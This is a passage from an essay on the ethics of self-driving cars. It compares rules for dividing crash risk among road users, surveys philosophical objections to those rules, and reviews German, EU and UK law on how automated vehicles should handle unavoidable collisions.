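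Prospect quotes Iyad Rahwan, one of the Moral Machine's creators, defending trolley cases as an abstraction of trade-offs that arise in ordinary driving, such as how aggressively a car overtakes. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) compares such trade-offs to bull bars, the rigid metal bars that some owners fit to the front of their cars. A bull bar protects the vehicle but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. Nobody who fits one has decided to kill anyone, and after a crash it may be impossible to prove that the bar made the difference. Across a whole country's traffic, however, bull bars trade some people's safety for other people's. On this argument, a fleet's small adjustments together amount to a trolley case.

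Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, proposed that carmakers treat the ethics of driving as risk management, with the software calculating expected harm in ordinary driving as well as in crashes. This method always produces a decision, whereas fixed rules can conflict. It also avoids a problem with strictly ranked rules, under which a car programmed to avoid other vehicles above all else might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of escaping a crash, even if braking would make the crash much milder.

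Goodall also saw that risk can be divided unfairly even when the total is low. In 2014 two Google engineers patented a way of positioning a car within its lane. In their example, a car between a large truck and a small car moves towards the small car, presumably because hitting it would be less dangerous overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more. The drivers of small cars never agreed to this and may also be poorer, since small cars tend to be cheap.

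*Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) raises similar questions about a pedestrian crossing with limited visibility. A human driver told to slow down knows roughly what that means on a particular street at a particular hour, but a machine needs a precise strategy. Himmelreich calls this the challenge of specificity. There is also a challenge of scale, as in the example of passing cyclists, because a difference too small to matter in one person's driving could cause many injuries across a fleet.

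Himmelreich cites evidence that human drivers discriminate by age, race and income when they yield to pedestrians, so a network trained on their behaviour could learn to give some people less room. American liability law could have a similar effect even without biased data, because damages for a death depend on the income that dependants lose. This gives a company a reason to have its cars drive more carefully in rich districts than in poor ones. A fleet that spread risk this unequally could still have an excellent overall safety record.

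Himmelreich also asks whether a passenger who is late should be able to pay for less cautious driving. The passenger would save time, but pedestrians would bear some of the added risk and get nothing in return.

### Rival rules for dividing the danger

Let Rᵢ be the risk to person i, meaning the chance of harm multiplied by its severity. Four rules for sharing out risk tell the car to choose the manoeuvre with the lowest value of one of these:

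- **total risk:** Σ Rᵢ
- **greatest individual risk:** max Rᵢ
- **inequality:** the average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of people
- **risk weighted by responsibility:** Σ (1 − rᵢ) × Rᵢ, where rᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for people who did more to create the danger

The table shows how they apply to the earlier example of a car that can brake in its lane (A), brake and steer part-way (B) or steer into a barrier (C). The figures are percentages. In the last row, the passenger's responsibility is set at 0.5 and everyone else's at 0.

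| What the rule minimises | A (pedestrian 6) | B (pedestrian 2, cyclist 3, passenger 2) | C (passenger 8) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 6 | 7 | 8 | A |
| Greatest individual risk | 6 | 3 | 8 | B |
| Inequality | 4 | 0.7 | 5.3 | B |
| Risk weighted by responsibility | 6 | 6 | 4 | C |

The inequality rule can't be used alone. A manoeuvre that gave all three people a 10 per cent risk of death would get the best possible score, zero, even though each of them would be safer under B.

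Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, defends the rule of minimising the greatest individual risk, usually called maximin because it maximises the lowest chance of survival. He thinks the function of morality is to make cooperation possible among self-interested beings, and he takes the rule from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing who they would be in it. He thought they would make the worst outcome as good as possible, whereas Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to argue for the best average outcome.

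Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) applies Leben's algorithm to an example. A car can brake and hit four pedestrians, leaving each with a 5 per cent chance of survival, or swerve into a wall, leaving its passenger with a 1 per cent chance. Anyone not involved in the collision has a 99 per cent chance. The algorithm compares the lowest chance under each option, 5 per cent and 1 per cent, and chooses the option with the higher one, so the car brakes. If the lowest chances are equal, it compares the next-lowest, and it chooses at random only if all the chances are equal.

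Braking leads to about 3.8 expected deaths and swerving to about 1.0. The algorithm still selects braking because it raises the worst chance of survival by four percentage points. If the passenger had a 5 per cent chance of survival and the pedestrians 1 per cent, the car would swerve. The rule also favours whoever is most likely to die, which could discourage people from protecting themselves. Leben replies that such dilemmas are too rare to outweigh the usual benefits of taking care.

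Geoff Keeling, a philosopher who rejects Leben's algorithm, points out that it would save the larger group if the outcomes were certain. The worst chance of survival would be zero either way, so the algorithm would move to the next comparison, which would favour the option with more survivors. It therefore gives the popular answer in a trolley case, but can give a different one when the victims' chances of survival differ by a few percentage points.

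Keeling's main objection uses an axiom of decision theory called the Archimedean property. If someone prefers a good outcome to a middling one, and the middling one to a terrible one, the axiom implies that some chance of the terrible outcome is small enough to be worth taking for the sake of the good one. People take such chances whenever they cross a road to buy something. Maximin never allows this. If one manoeuvre leaves one person with a 4 per cent chance of survival and 99 others with a 99 per cent chance, while another leaves all hundred with a 5 per cent chance, maximin requires the second, with 95 expected deaths instead of about two. Someone with a one in a hundred chance of being the unlucky person would be foolish to agree to that. The objection seems decisive against using maximin alone, but it doesn't rule out giving some extra weight to whoever is in most danger.

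Goodall suggested an approach of this kind, in which the penalty for a possible death rises faster than its probability. A simple version minimises Σ Rᵢᵏ. When k is 1, this is the total risk, and as k becomes very large, only the greatest risk matters. In the three-option example, the car switches from A to B when k reaches about 1.2, so slight extra concern for the pedestrian is enough to change the manoeuvre.

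### Who created the danger

Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, argues that a fair division of risk must consider how the danger arose. In one case, three friends race home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering onto a footpath, where a man is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she must not swerve, because the friends' choice created the danger and the man had no part in it. In a second case, three marathon runners take a wrong turn because of a misleading sign and jump over a barrier into traffic. They had good reason to think the road was closed, so Kauppinen thinks they have as strong a claim to protection as a passer-by, and the driver should save the greater number.

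In his terms, the three friends are "liable" to the harm, meaning that they have lost their right not to suffer it, not that they deserve it. A person is liable if they had a reasonable alternative but voluntarily did something they could have known might endanger people. Where they can, drivers and programmers should shift risk from people who are not liable to people who are.

This has an unwelcome result for passengers. Suppose a well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control through freak circumstances, and it can either hit a woman sunbathing in a park or go into a ravine, where its user will probably die. The user knew that cars sometimes endanger people and chose to travel in one anyway, while the woman did nothing risky. A human driver might be allowed to save herself, because she can't be morally required to make such a large sacrifice. The programmer doesn't have that excuse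 because he isn't in danger, so the car should normally direct the larger share of the risk towards its user. In the three-option example, the car should therefore choose C, provided that the pedestrian wasn't reckless.

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that this user did nothing different from any other user and was just unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck removes blame but not liability. His answer is less convincing for someone who takes a self-driving taxi because it is safer for pedestrians than driving themselves. That passenger has reduced the danger to others, yet is still liable on Kauppinen's account if they could easily have taken a bus.

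With the weighted formula, C wins only if the passenger's responsibility is above 0.25, and Kauppinen thinks a careful user's liability is low. He still reaches C because he gives shifting risk towards liable people priority over minimising the total, rather than treating liability as a discount. However, he suggests that the car could reflect a small difference in liability by choosing its direction at random, with the odds against the user.

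The rest of Kauppinen's theory is hard to program. Someone who runs into the road may be reckless, lost or fleeing from an attacker, and a car can't easily distinguish these cases. Kauppinen thinks people are fairly good at such judgements, and concludes that we have some reason to restrict self-driving cars in places where they would constantly meet pedestrians and human drivers. He accepts that any restriction has to be weighed against the injuries the cars would prevent.

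### Planners that share out risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combined all four rules in working software. For each candidate path, their planner estimates the risk to every road user. Paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk are allowed only if no better kind of path is available. If overtaking a cyclist would break this limit, the car stays behind. The planner then scores the remaining paths for risk, comfort and progress. Its score for risk is

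J = w_B × average risk + w_E × inequality + w_M × (greatest harm)^γ − w_B × discount for responsibility

The w's are weights, and γ is a constant of at least 1. Harm ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on speed, mass, and the angle and area of the impact. The team used American crash records to relate these factors to the chance of serious injury, with separate models for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The harm calculation leaves out age and sex.

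The third term differs from Leben's rule because it depends on the worst possible injury, however unlikely. In the three-option example, every bad outcome is a death, so the term is the same for every option. Without the responsibility discount, equal weights lead to B. The car chooses B whenever the weight on inequality is more than a tenth of the weight on average risk, and A when it is less. A seemingly technical weight can therefore determine whether one pedestrian bears the whole risk or three people share it.

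Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the risk to the car, and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the hundred highest risks for each group, the ethical planner left the car with about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. The evidence from simulated crashes was weaker, because total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The team attributed this partly to the small number of accidents.

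The team left out the discount for responsibility because the other road users in the simulation didn't react to the car. The discount is supposed to discourage people from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop, but this effect remains untested. The team recommended no particular weights and wanted society to agree on them. The Technical University of Munich's press release *Autonomous driving* said that road tests would follow.

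*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) extends the approach by using its terms for average risk, inequality and greatest harm to train a planner by reinforcement learning, so that the car learns a fair division of risk instead of calculating one for each path. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that Geisslinger's planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. When a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its planner may calculate that there is plenty of room, but the other driver doesn't know what the car will do next.

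Tolksdorf and colleagues tested three planners in 683 simulated scenarios. The first minimised risk as estimated from the car's position, the second minimised it as estimated from other road users' positions, and the third minimised the average of the two. Compared with the first, the third raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered other road users' risk by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The second planner gave the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the car.

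These percentages partly measure other people's uncertainty, which the researchers set by hand at low, moderate or high. As in Geisslinger's tests, the other road users never reacted, so the simulation couldn't show whether being predictable prevents crashes. In real traffic, a confused driver may brake suddenly, which is a good reason for a car to be predictable. The simulated car merged into a narrow gap when the other drivers were fairly certain what it would do, but waited for a larger one when they were less certain. Drivers who watched the road carefully could therefore end up with less room, a problem similar to that of the motorcyclist's helmet.

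Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, go beyond risk. Their framework, published in July 2025, scores a path by how well it fits the reasons of the people it affects:

score = B(w) × Σ wᵢ × Fᵢ

The framework scores a path using Fᵢ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the path satisfies person i's reasons; wᵢ, that person's weight; and B, which lowers the score when the weights are unequal. The test case is based on a real incident in which a Tesla stayed behind a slow cyclist on a road where double yellow lines forbid overtaking. It includes a policymaker who wants the car to obey the law, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants to be safe and comfortable. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

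The formulas don't show that cars should squeeze past cyclists, because they include no probability of injury. If they measure distance in metres and time in seconds, as seems likely, passing one metre closer than the cyclist would like lowers her safety score by about 18 per cent, and each extra second of waiting lowers the driver's score by the same proportion. Most people would not treat these as equally important. The cyclist's score also falls if a car follows her for too long, so staying behind can lower both scores. B is meant to stop the framework from ignoring anybody, but it can't change which path the framework chooses because it multiplies every path's score by the same number. The framework's main advantage is that it makes such assumptions visible, so that a cyclist can dispute them.

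### Why braking may be the only good option

All these rules assume that the car has several manoeuvres worth comparing. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that in an emergency the only one worth considering is to brake as hard as possible in a straight line.

The argument is based on tyre grip. A rolling tyre grips the road better than a sliding one, but it can supply only so much force before it starts to slide. Braking and steering share this limited supply, roughly as follows:

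braking² + sideways acceleration² ≤ grip²

If the available grip is 10 metres per second squared and the car uses 6 to turn, it has 8 left for braking. A car travelling at 50 km/h with 8 metres in which to brake would slow to about 21 km/h if it braked in a straight line. If it also swerved, it would still be moving forward at about 29 km/h. This difference matters because, in research that Davnall cites, a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 and more than five times the risk at 30. A swerving car is also more likely to skid or spin and hit something sideways. At 30 mph, drivers had a 3 per cent risk of death in a frontal impact and a 25 per cent risk in an impact to their side of the car.

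These figures alone don't settle whether the car should brake or swerve, because in the same example a swerve would move the car about 1.6 metres sideways, which might be enough to miss the pedestrian altogether. Davnall also argues that the car can't know enough about where a swerve will take it. The verge may hide a ditch, someone may step out of a shop, or the pedestrian may jump in the same direction. Davnall would have the car brake even if the roadside looked empty. That seems too strict when the sensors have a clear view of a free lane, but the argument is persuasive when there are people in every possible path, as in a trolley case.

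On this view, the risks given for B in the three-option example are probably too low. If they were 5, 7 and 4 per cent instead, A would have the lowest total risk and the lowest maximum risk, so the two rules would agree. Kauppinen's rule could still favour C. The argument also applies only to emergencies in which a single vehicle is moving. If a truck is heading straight for the car, braking to a halt does little to make the collision less severe.

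Davnall leaves open how a car should share out risk in ordinary driving. The argument does support driving more slowly in narrow lanes, so that the car stays in its lane during an emergency stop, but someone must still decide how much of the passengers' time that extra safety is worth.

### A risk for everyone and a death for someone

A distribution of risk can be fair before anyone is hurt (*ex ante*), but after a crash (*ex post*) the victim has suffered all the harm and everyone else has escaped it. Perhaps the hardest question for this view is whether the fair distribution of risk justifies the victim's death.

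In a hypothetical city of a million people, letting self-driving cars pass parked vans slightly faster would save everybody ten hours a year and expose each person to an extra one-in-a-million risk of death each year. Judged ex ante, by the risks and benefits each person can expect, the policy gives nobody much to complain about, since people often take larger risks for less. Judged ex post, by what actually happens, about one person a year dies so that the others can save ten hours each. Almost nobody would kill a particular person for that, however many people saved time. The makers can't say that they are merely taking a chance, because the probability that nobody dies over ten years is only about 1 in 22,000.

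If the same danger fell entirely on a thousand cyclists, one person a year would still die, but each cyclist would face a risk of 1 in 1,000 and have a far stronger complaint. The ex ante view can explain this difference, but someone who takes the ex post view misses it, because the final harm is one death a year in both cities.

The ex post view is also hard to apply consistently. Davnall borrows an example from Barbara Fried, in which a city considers building a sports stadium and construction carries a small risk of killing a worker. People argue about how much the city should spend on safety, not about whether a life is worth some entertainment. Davnall uses the example against Derek Parfit, who thought that moral inquiry should first decide what to do when all the facts are known and only then turn to risk. Drawing on Fried, Nyholm and Jilles Smids, Davnall argues that how much risk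 one person may impose on another is a moral question from the start.

Even so, ex ante reasoning becomes less convincing as the danger concentrates on one person. Goodall notes that the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $9.4 million when comparing safety projects. Paying that sum doesn't entitle anyone to kill somebody, and rescuers don't consult the figure when miners are trapped underground. This suggests that a one-in-a-million risk of death and a near-certain death differ in more than probability, though it doesn't show at what level of risk the further difference begins.

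Nobody asked the people exposed to the small risk whether they accept it, so it is also misleading to say that everyone does. Kauppinen uses T. M. Scanlon's idea that people have a weaker complaint about a harm if they had a real opportunity to avoid it. A child walking to school has no such opportunity, unlike someone who orders a ride. To justify the risk to her, the makers would have to show that she is safer than she would be among human drivers. A fleet could meet that test if it made every group safer, but not if it reduced total deaths by moving danger from passengers to pedestrians.

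The ex ante view can also give different answers depending on how far ahead one looks. If everyone is equally likely to be the pedestrian, the cyclist or the passenger in the three-option emergency, a policy of always choosing A gives each person the lowest risk of death, so the rule of minimising the greatest individual risk leads to A. Once a particular pedestrian has stepped into the road, the same rule leads to B, because her risk under A is now 6 per cent. Leben applies the rule at this later moment, although his argument for it relies on a bargain among people who don't yet know who they will be.

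There is no conflict for someone who only walks, because B is safer for her than A however early the makers chose the policy. The case for A therefore depends on the extent to which the people the cars endanger also ride in them.

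## The view that law and public decision should settle the matter

Two neighbours use the same crossing every morning. One thinks a car in an emergency should save the larger number of people. The other thinks it should never steer towards someone who was out of danger. If they disagreed about diet or religion, each could live by their own view, but whatever policy the cars on their street follow applies to both of them.

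Some philosophers and lawyers conclude that the main question is what people may impose on one another when they disagree. That question would remain even if someone proved the correct theory of harm or found the fairest way to divide risk, because a company with that knowledge would still be deciding for strangers which dangers they have to live with.

### The political argument

*Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (Himmelreich, 2020) starts with left turns across oncoming traffic, which are among the most dangerous manoeuvres in ordinary driving. Cars in a fleet can avoid these turns by going round the block, which takes passengers longer, or they can turn through small gaps in the traffic, which is less safe. The small risk of each turn adds up to a significant number of injuries across a fleet.

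A developer might try to derive the right balance from a moral theory. Himmelreich objects that nobody has settled which theory is correct, and that even a correct one shouldn't go straight into the software, because people should be free to do what they believe is right and to make some mistakes. The developer might instead measure how people drive or survey their opinions. Such data can reflect people's prejudices, and it shows disagreements without resolving them. If 60 per cent of people favoured quick left turns, somebody would still have to decide whether that is enough to bind the other 40 per cent, a question another survey couldn't settle.

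Himmelreich thinks political philosophy is better equipped for this because it has long dealt with three concerns: people often disagree for good reasons, they should be free to run their own lives within limits, and not everyone who could make a decision has the authority to make it. He compares the problem to eating meat. Even if everybody agreed it was wrong, a private company would have no right to regulate it.

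The most important concern for cars is who has the authority to decide. When the Mercedes executive said that his company's cars would put their occupants first, people could object both to the policy and to a carmaker deciding it at all. Kirchmair (2023) makes the second objection in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, arguing that companies and private individuals may not make life-or-death decisions except in emergencies, such as when their own lives are at stake, so legislators have to make this one.

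Himmelreich's practical suggestions are less persuasive. One is to let passengers set some driving parameters, out of respect for their different values. This is harmless when they choose how smoothly the car brakes. But a setting for left turns changes the danger to oncoming drivers, who have their own values and no say in the setting.

### "What shall we do?"

Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, accept much of this argument but think Himmelreich does not go far enough, since he still presents his proposals as ethics. They distinguish moral thinking, which tries to answer "What shall I do?" considering other people's interests, from political thinking, which tries to answer "What shall we do?" given a community's ends and means. The distinction does not depend on how many people are involved, so a rich donor who feeds thousands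 is answering a moral question, while a lone official drafting a traffic rule is answering a political one.

On this account, legislators should treat citizens' moral convictions as social facts. The convictions affect which policies will work, and preserving them may be among a community's ends, but they don't determine which policy to choose. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues support this with a thought experiment in which some philosophers discover the true moral theory and tell parliament what it implies for cars. Other experts would tell parliament something different, and legislators would have to decide what to do about the disagreement, which is a political problem even if one group of experts is right.

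Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues also answer an argument that the law is too crude to work without ethics. In an example from Patrick Lin, a law-abiding car stops in front of a small branch because going round it would mean crossing a double yellow line. A human driver would check for traffic and cross. Their reply is that many legal systems already excuse breaking a rule when obeying it would do more harm. That excuse covers the branch, but to apply it a court must still make a moral judgment about which harm is greater. People disagree about this when the harms fall on different people.

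They conclude that a country should treat all its self-driving cars as a single fleet under shared rules, rather than let each company keep its own "code of ethics". Governments should also ask citizens about the public good, not only about their private reactions to imaginary crashes. A consensus conference, where citizens deliberate with experts, is one way to do this. They suggest that a parliament might reasonably give priority to pedestrians in most emergencies, because pedestrians are the weaker side and everybody walks on some days and rides on others.

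Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues measure good politics by how well it serves the ends a community has. They accept that a society may rank freedom above safety, as some do with guns. By the same standard, a city that cared a lot about traffic flow and little about cyclists could be governing itself well while its cars ran cyclists over. They would answer that anyone may still condemn the city on moral grounds. But a voter deciding whether to change the city's rule needs to know whether those grounds should count, and it would be odd to tell her that they are only facts about what her neighbours believe.

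### The Wrong Question Argument

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, presses a similar point against Himmelreich's original version of the argument. He calls it the Wrong Question Argument, because it holds that trolley cases answer a question about morality when society faces a question about collective choice. In his reconstruction it runs as follows:

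1. People do not agree on which moral principles are true.
2. A rule drawn from any such principle is therefore unlikely to win broad acceptance.
3. A rule for self-driving cars must win broad acceptance.
4. So the task is to combine people's values into a social choice, not to find out what morality requires.

Keeling accepts the third step and disputes the second. The best arguments for laws against theft and murder are partly moral, and those laws are widely accepted. Most people seem to think that if an act is wrong, that is one reason to have a law against it, though other considerations may outweigh that reason.

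Keeling also denies that the conclusion follows. In economics, a social choice problem is the task of finding a function that turns individuals' rankings of the options into one collective ranking. If the rules for cars were a problem of this kind, people's preferences would completely determine the right answer, and acceptance would be sufficient as well as necessary. Keeling thinks this is clearly wrong. If the public endorsed an immoral rule, there would be a moral reason to reject it. If killing is worse than letting die, there is a reason to build that difference into cars whether or not the public cares about it. He concedes only that the problem has a social choice element.

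This reply succeeds against the claim that moral arguments are beside the point, but it is less effective against the argument from authority. A neighbour who is right about what cars should do has an excellent reason to vote for that rule and persuade others to vote for it. Neither being right nor being a carmaker entitles her to install it in everybody's cars. Moral theory can give reasons to the people who decide without settling who should decide. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues side with Keeling against social choice, because they too deny that tallying preferences could determine the answer.

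### Adding up votes

The public cannot vote on every possible crash, because the possibilities are endless and each crash is over in a second. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the Moral Machine, tried to hold the vote in advance. They used the choices of about 1.3 million visitors to the site to build a statistical model of each visitor's preferences, so that the models' predictions could be counted as votes on cases nobody had seen.

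A list of numbers describes each outcome, such as how many people survive and how many of them were crossing legally. Each voter i has a matching list of weights, βᵢ. For two outcomes x and y, the model is

P(voter i prefers x to y) = Φ(βᵢ · (x − y))

The dot means multiplying each difference between the outcomes by the voter's weight for it and adding the results. Φ turns that total into a probability. A total of zero gives one half, and a large positive total gives nearly 1. The computer finds the weights that best fit each voter's past choices, averages the weights of all the voters, and picks the outcome that scores highest with the averaged weights. The team proved that a wide family of voting rules would pick the same outcome once the weights are averaged.

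The averaging step is contestable. In a hypothetical case, a car can spare either two people crossing against the signal or one person crossing legally. Three voters each give 1 point for each life. Two of them give half a point for obeying the signal, so they score the options 2 and 1.5 and prefer to save the two. The third gives 4 points for obeying the signal, so that voter scores the options 2 and 5 and prefers to save the one. The average weight on the signal is about 1.7, which makes the scores 2 and 2.7. The system therefore saves the one, although two of the three voters wanted to save the two.

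The weights come from choices between pairs, and a visitor who always chooses the same way gets larger weights than one who wavers. The weights therefore partly reflect consistency, so a defender can't infer from them that the third voter cares more. It is also hard to see why consistency or caring should count for more than a second person's vote.

Ordinary majority voting would avoid that problem, but it can fail to produce a winner. Suppose the three manoeuvres in the earlier example are labelled A (braking in lane), B (steering part-way) and C (hitting the barrier). A third of the public ranks them A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever manoeuvre the car makes, two thirds of the public would have preferred a particular alternative. Someone has to choose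 a rule for breaking the cycle, because the votes don't determine which rule to use.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls offered a different test. He asked how a society can be just when its citizens reasonably hold incompatible religious and philosophical views. He answered that people who use state power over one another owe each other a justification that all of them could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens, which philosophers call public justification. A legislator may have religious reasons for supporting a law on hospitals, but she must also be able to defend it to people who don't share her faith. Rawls meant the test mainly for constitutional matters and basic justice. These seem to include who may expose whom to a risk of death, but not details such as how smoothly a taxi should brake.

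The test would exclude some rules that voters could approve. The Moral Machine's visitors spared executives more often than homeless people, but nobody could justify a rule based on that preference to a homeless person as an equal. Nor could a carmaker justify a rule to a pedestrian by saying that its customers paid for protection. The test would also stop a government from adopting a rule merely because utilitarianism, or Kant's philosophy, is true.

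Public justification requires a rule to rest on reasons that anybody can understand, whatever their philosophy. "Fewer people will die" is such a reason, and so is "people on the pavement should be able to count on being left alone". Because the rules based on these reasons both pass, citizens still need a fair procedure, probably a vote in parliament, to pick one. Public justification is better understood as a limit on what they may vote for than as a replacement for voting.

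### A commission that could not agree

Germany has gone furthest in trying to settle the question by expert commission and legislation. In 2016 the transport minister set up an ethics commission that included lawyers and philosophers, under the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. It published its code the following year. Kirchmair quotes the rules that bear on crashes:

- **Rule 7:** Protecting human life comes before protecting animals or property.
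- **Rule 8:** Genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, depend on the actual situation, so nobody can standardise them or program an answer that is beyond ethical question.
- **Rule 9:** Cars must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It is also wrong to "offset" victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but those who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't.

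The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, quotes the code's requirement that designers keep critical situations from arising "in the first place". The centre also finds the last part of Rule 9 ambiguous. Passengers always help create traffic risks, so the rule might permit a car to sacrifice them, and people may not want to buy such a car.

The rules against offsetting lives are based on a judgment of Germany's constitutional court about hijacked aircraft. The court held that a state which sacrifices innocent people to save others treats them as mere instruments. The commission's members saw that cars differ from this case, because nobody knows at the time of programming who the victims will be. Software that lowers everyone's risk equally is in the interest even of those who later die, and some members thought this made it compatible with human dignity. The commission still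 declined to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. It allowed that minimising harm might be permissible when several people are already in immediate danger, but acknowledged that its experts disagreed about this too.

Kirchmair rightly calls the result confused. But the commission was torn between judging a rule by the risks people face beforehand and judging it by what happens to them in the end, a conflict philosophers haven't resolved either. Kirchmair also thinks some of the confusion came from German lawyers. In 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can't stop and will kill somebody whichever way he steers. Kohler asked whether the state should punish him, and answered "certainly not". His answer concerns whether to excuse one frightened man afterwards, so it doesn't tell a legislator what rule to write for cars in advance.

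### What the law now requires

In 2021 parliament turned part of the code into law. A committee of the Deutscher Bundestag recommended the bill with the votes of the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the liberal FDP. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act now requires every self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

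Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims. As Kirchmair points out, it didn't replace the ban with a duty to save the greater number, so the Act doesn't settle the disagreement that had divided the commission. Because the cars will still do something when the case arises, the omission leaves the choice to the manufacturer, which is what this view sets out to prevent.

The details are in a decree, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which parliament last amended in May 2026. A car must detect the people, animals and objects around it, predict their movements, weigh the risks, and then brake or swerve accordingly. Its predictions must assume that other vehicles can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared, which means a vehicle ahead travelling at 50 km/h could stop within about 10 metres. The decree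 also forbids a car from ranking the safety of people outside it below the safety of its occupants, which Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule".

Other clauses concern the service as a whole. Before cars can run in an area, the local authority must find that they won't endanger people considerably more than ordinary traffic there does. The federal vehicle authority can demand access to a maker's software and algorithms, so it can find out how the maker has filled the gap in the Act.

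European Union Regulation 2022/1426, which applies to cars that a maker wants to sell in every member state, repeats the bans on weighing personal characteristics and on putting occupants first. It adds that a car's strategy for avoiding collisions should take account of how vulnerable the other road users are. It also gives an indicative standard for approval of one death per ten million hours of operation, or one per 300 million kilometres at an average of 30 km/h. According to a May 2026 paper by the German parliament's research service, also titled *Autonomes Fahren*, this route to approval is still limited to small series of 1,500 vehicles a year.

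Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. These principles must aim to ensure that self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Act has no clause about choosing between victims. UN working groups have drafted a global regulation on automated driving that would require manufacturers to demonstrate the safety of the whole system.

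| Law | Clauses on single crashes | Clauses on overall safety |
|---|---|---|
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e | Reduce harm, put human life first, ignore personal characteristics | Obey traffic law; stop safely when the system reaches its limits |
| German decree | Weigh the risks, then brake or swerve; do not put occupants first | No considerable extra danger compared with ordinary local traffic |
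| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Ignore personal characteristics; do not put occupants first; consider vulnerability | About one death per ten million hours, as an indication |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | None | As safe as careful and competent drivers; safer roads overall |

The British standard is stricter than the German decree's local test in one respect, because it compares cars with a careful and competent driver, while ordinary traffic includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But a fleet could meet either overall standard while shifting danger from passengers to cyclists, unless regulators also check each group separately. The clauses on single crashes don't prevent this, because most of them only specify the features a car must ignore.

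### Public opinion with human rights as a tie-breaker

Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, want legislators to go further and settle the dilemmas, with the public's help. Hölzer's (2025) review article in *Enter Technico* gives the fullest account of their method. Their method starts from collective reflective equilibrium in practice, a procedure that Julian Savulescu and two colleagues developed for controversial technologies. Researchers collect the public's moral preferences, discard those that come from bias or a badly designed survey, and compare the rest with the leading moral theories. A policy has more support the better it fits both the remaining preferences and the theories. Where the result is unclear, Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker.

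Age is their clearest example. Surveys give conflicting results, depending on whether people can choose equal treatment. Moral theories also disagree, since Kantians forbid distinguishing by age and a utilitarian may prefer to save those with more years left to live. Human rights law bans age discrimination in most jurisdictions, so the car should ignore age.

Paulo and Kirchmair think that people everywhere want cars to protect the larger group, and they consider this perhaps the most important finding of their book. But they wouldn't permit every way of doing so. In one of their cases, an empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to send a tiny car with one passenger into its path. They reject that, as most people reject pushing the man off the footbridge. Their rules for legislators are to reduce risk, put humans first, ignore personal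 characteristics, save the greatest number, respect traffic rules, and limit interference and deliberate killing as far as possible.

Hölzer doubts that the method decides as much as it seems to. The tie-breaker can exclude a policy, but several policies may still fit the theories, the surveys and human rights. In the case of age, human rights may only repeat a ban that Kantian ethics already supplies. Paulo and Kirchmair also rely on Bigman and Gray's finding that 81.6 per cent of people still chose to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer says the survey's supplementary data appear to show that 81.6 per cent chose equal treatment instead.

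If he is right, that survey is evidence against the preference for saving more lives rather than for it. The Moral Machine's slider data would still support the preference, but less strongly than an independent survey would, because the sliders' starting positions were based on visitors' earlier answers. Legislators who plan to rely on the finding should have the original data checked.

### Braking by default

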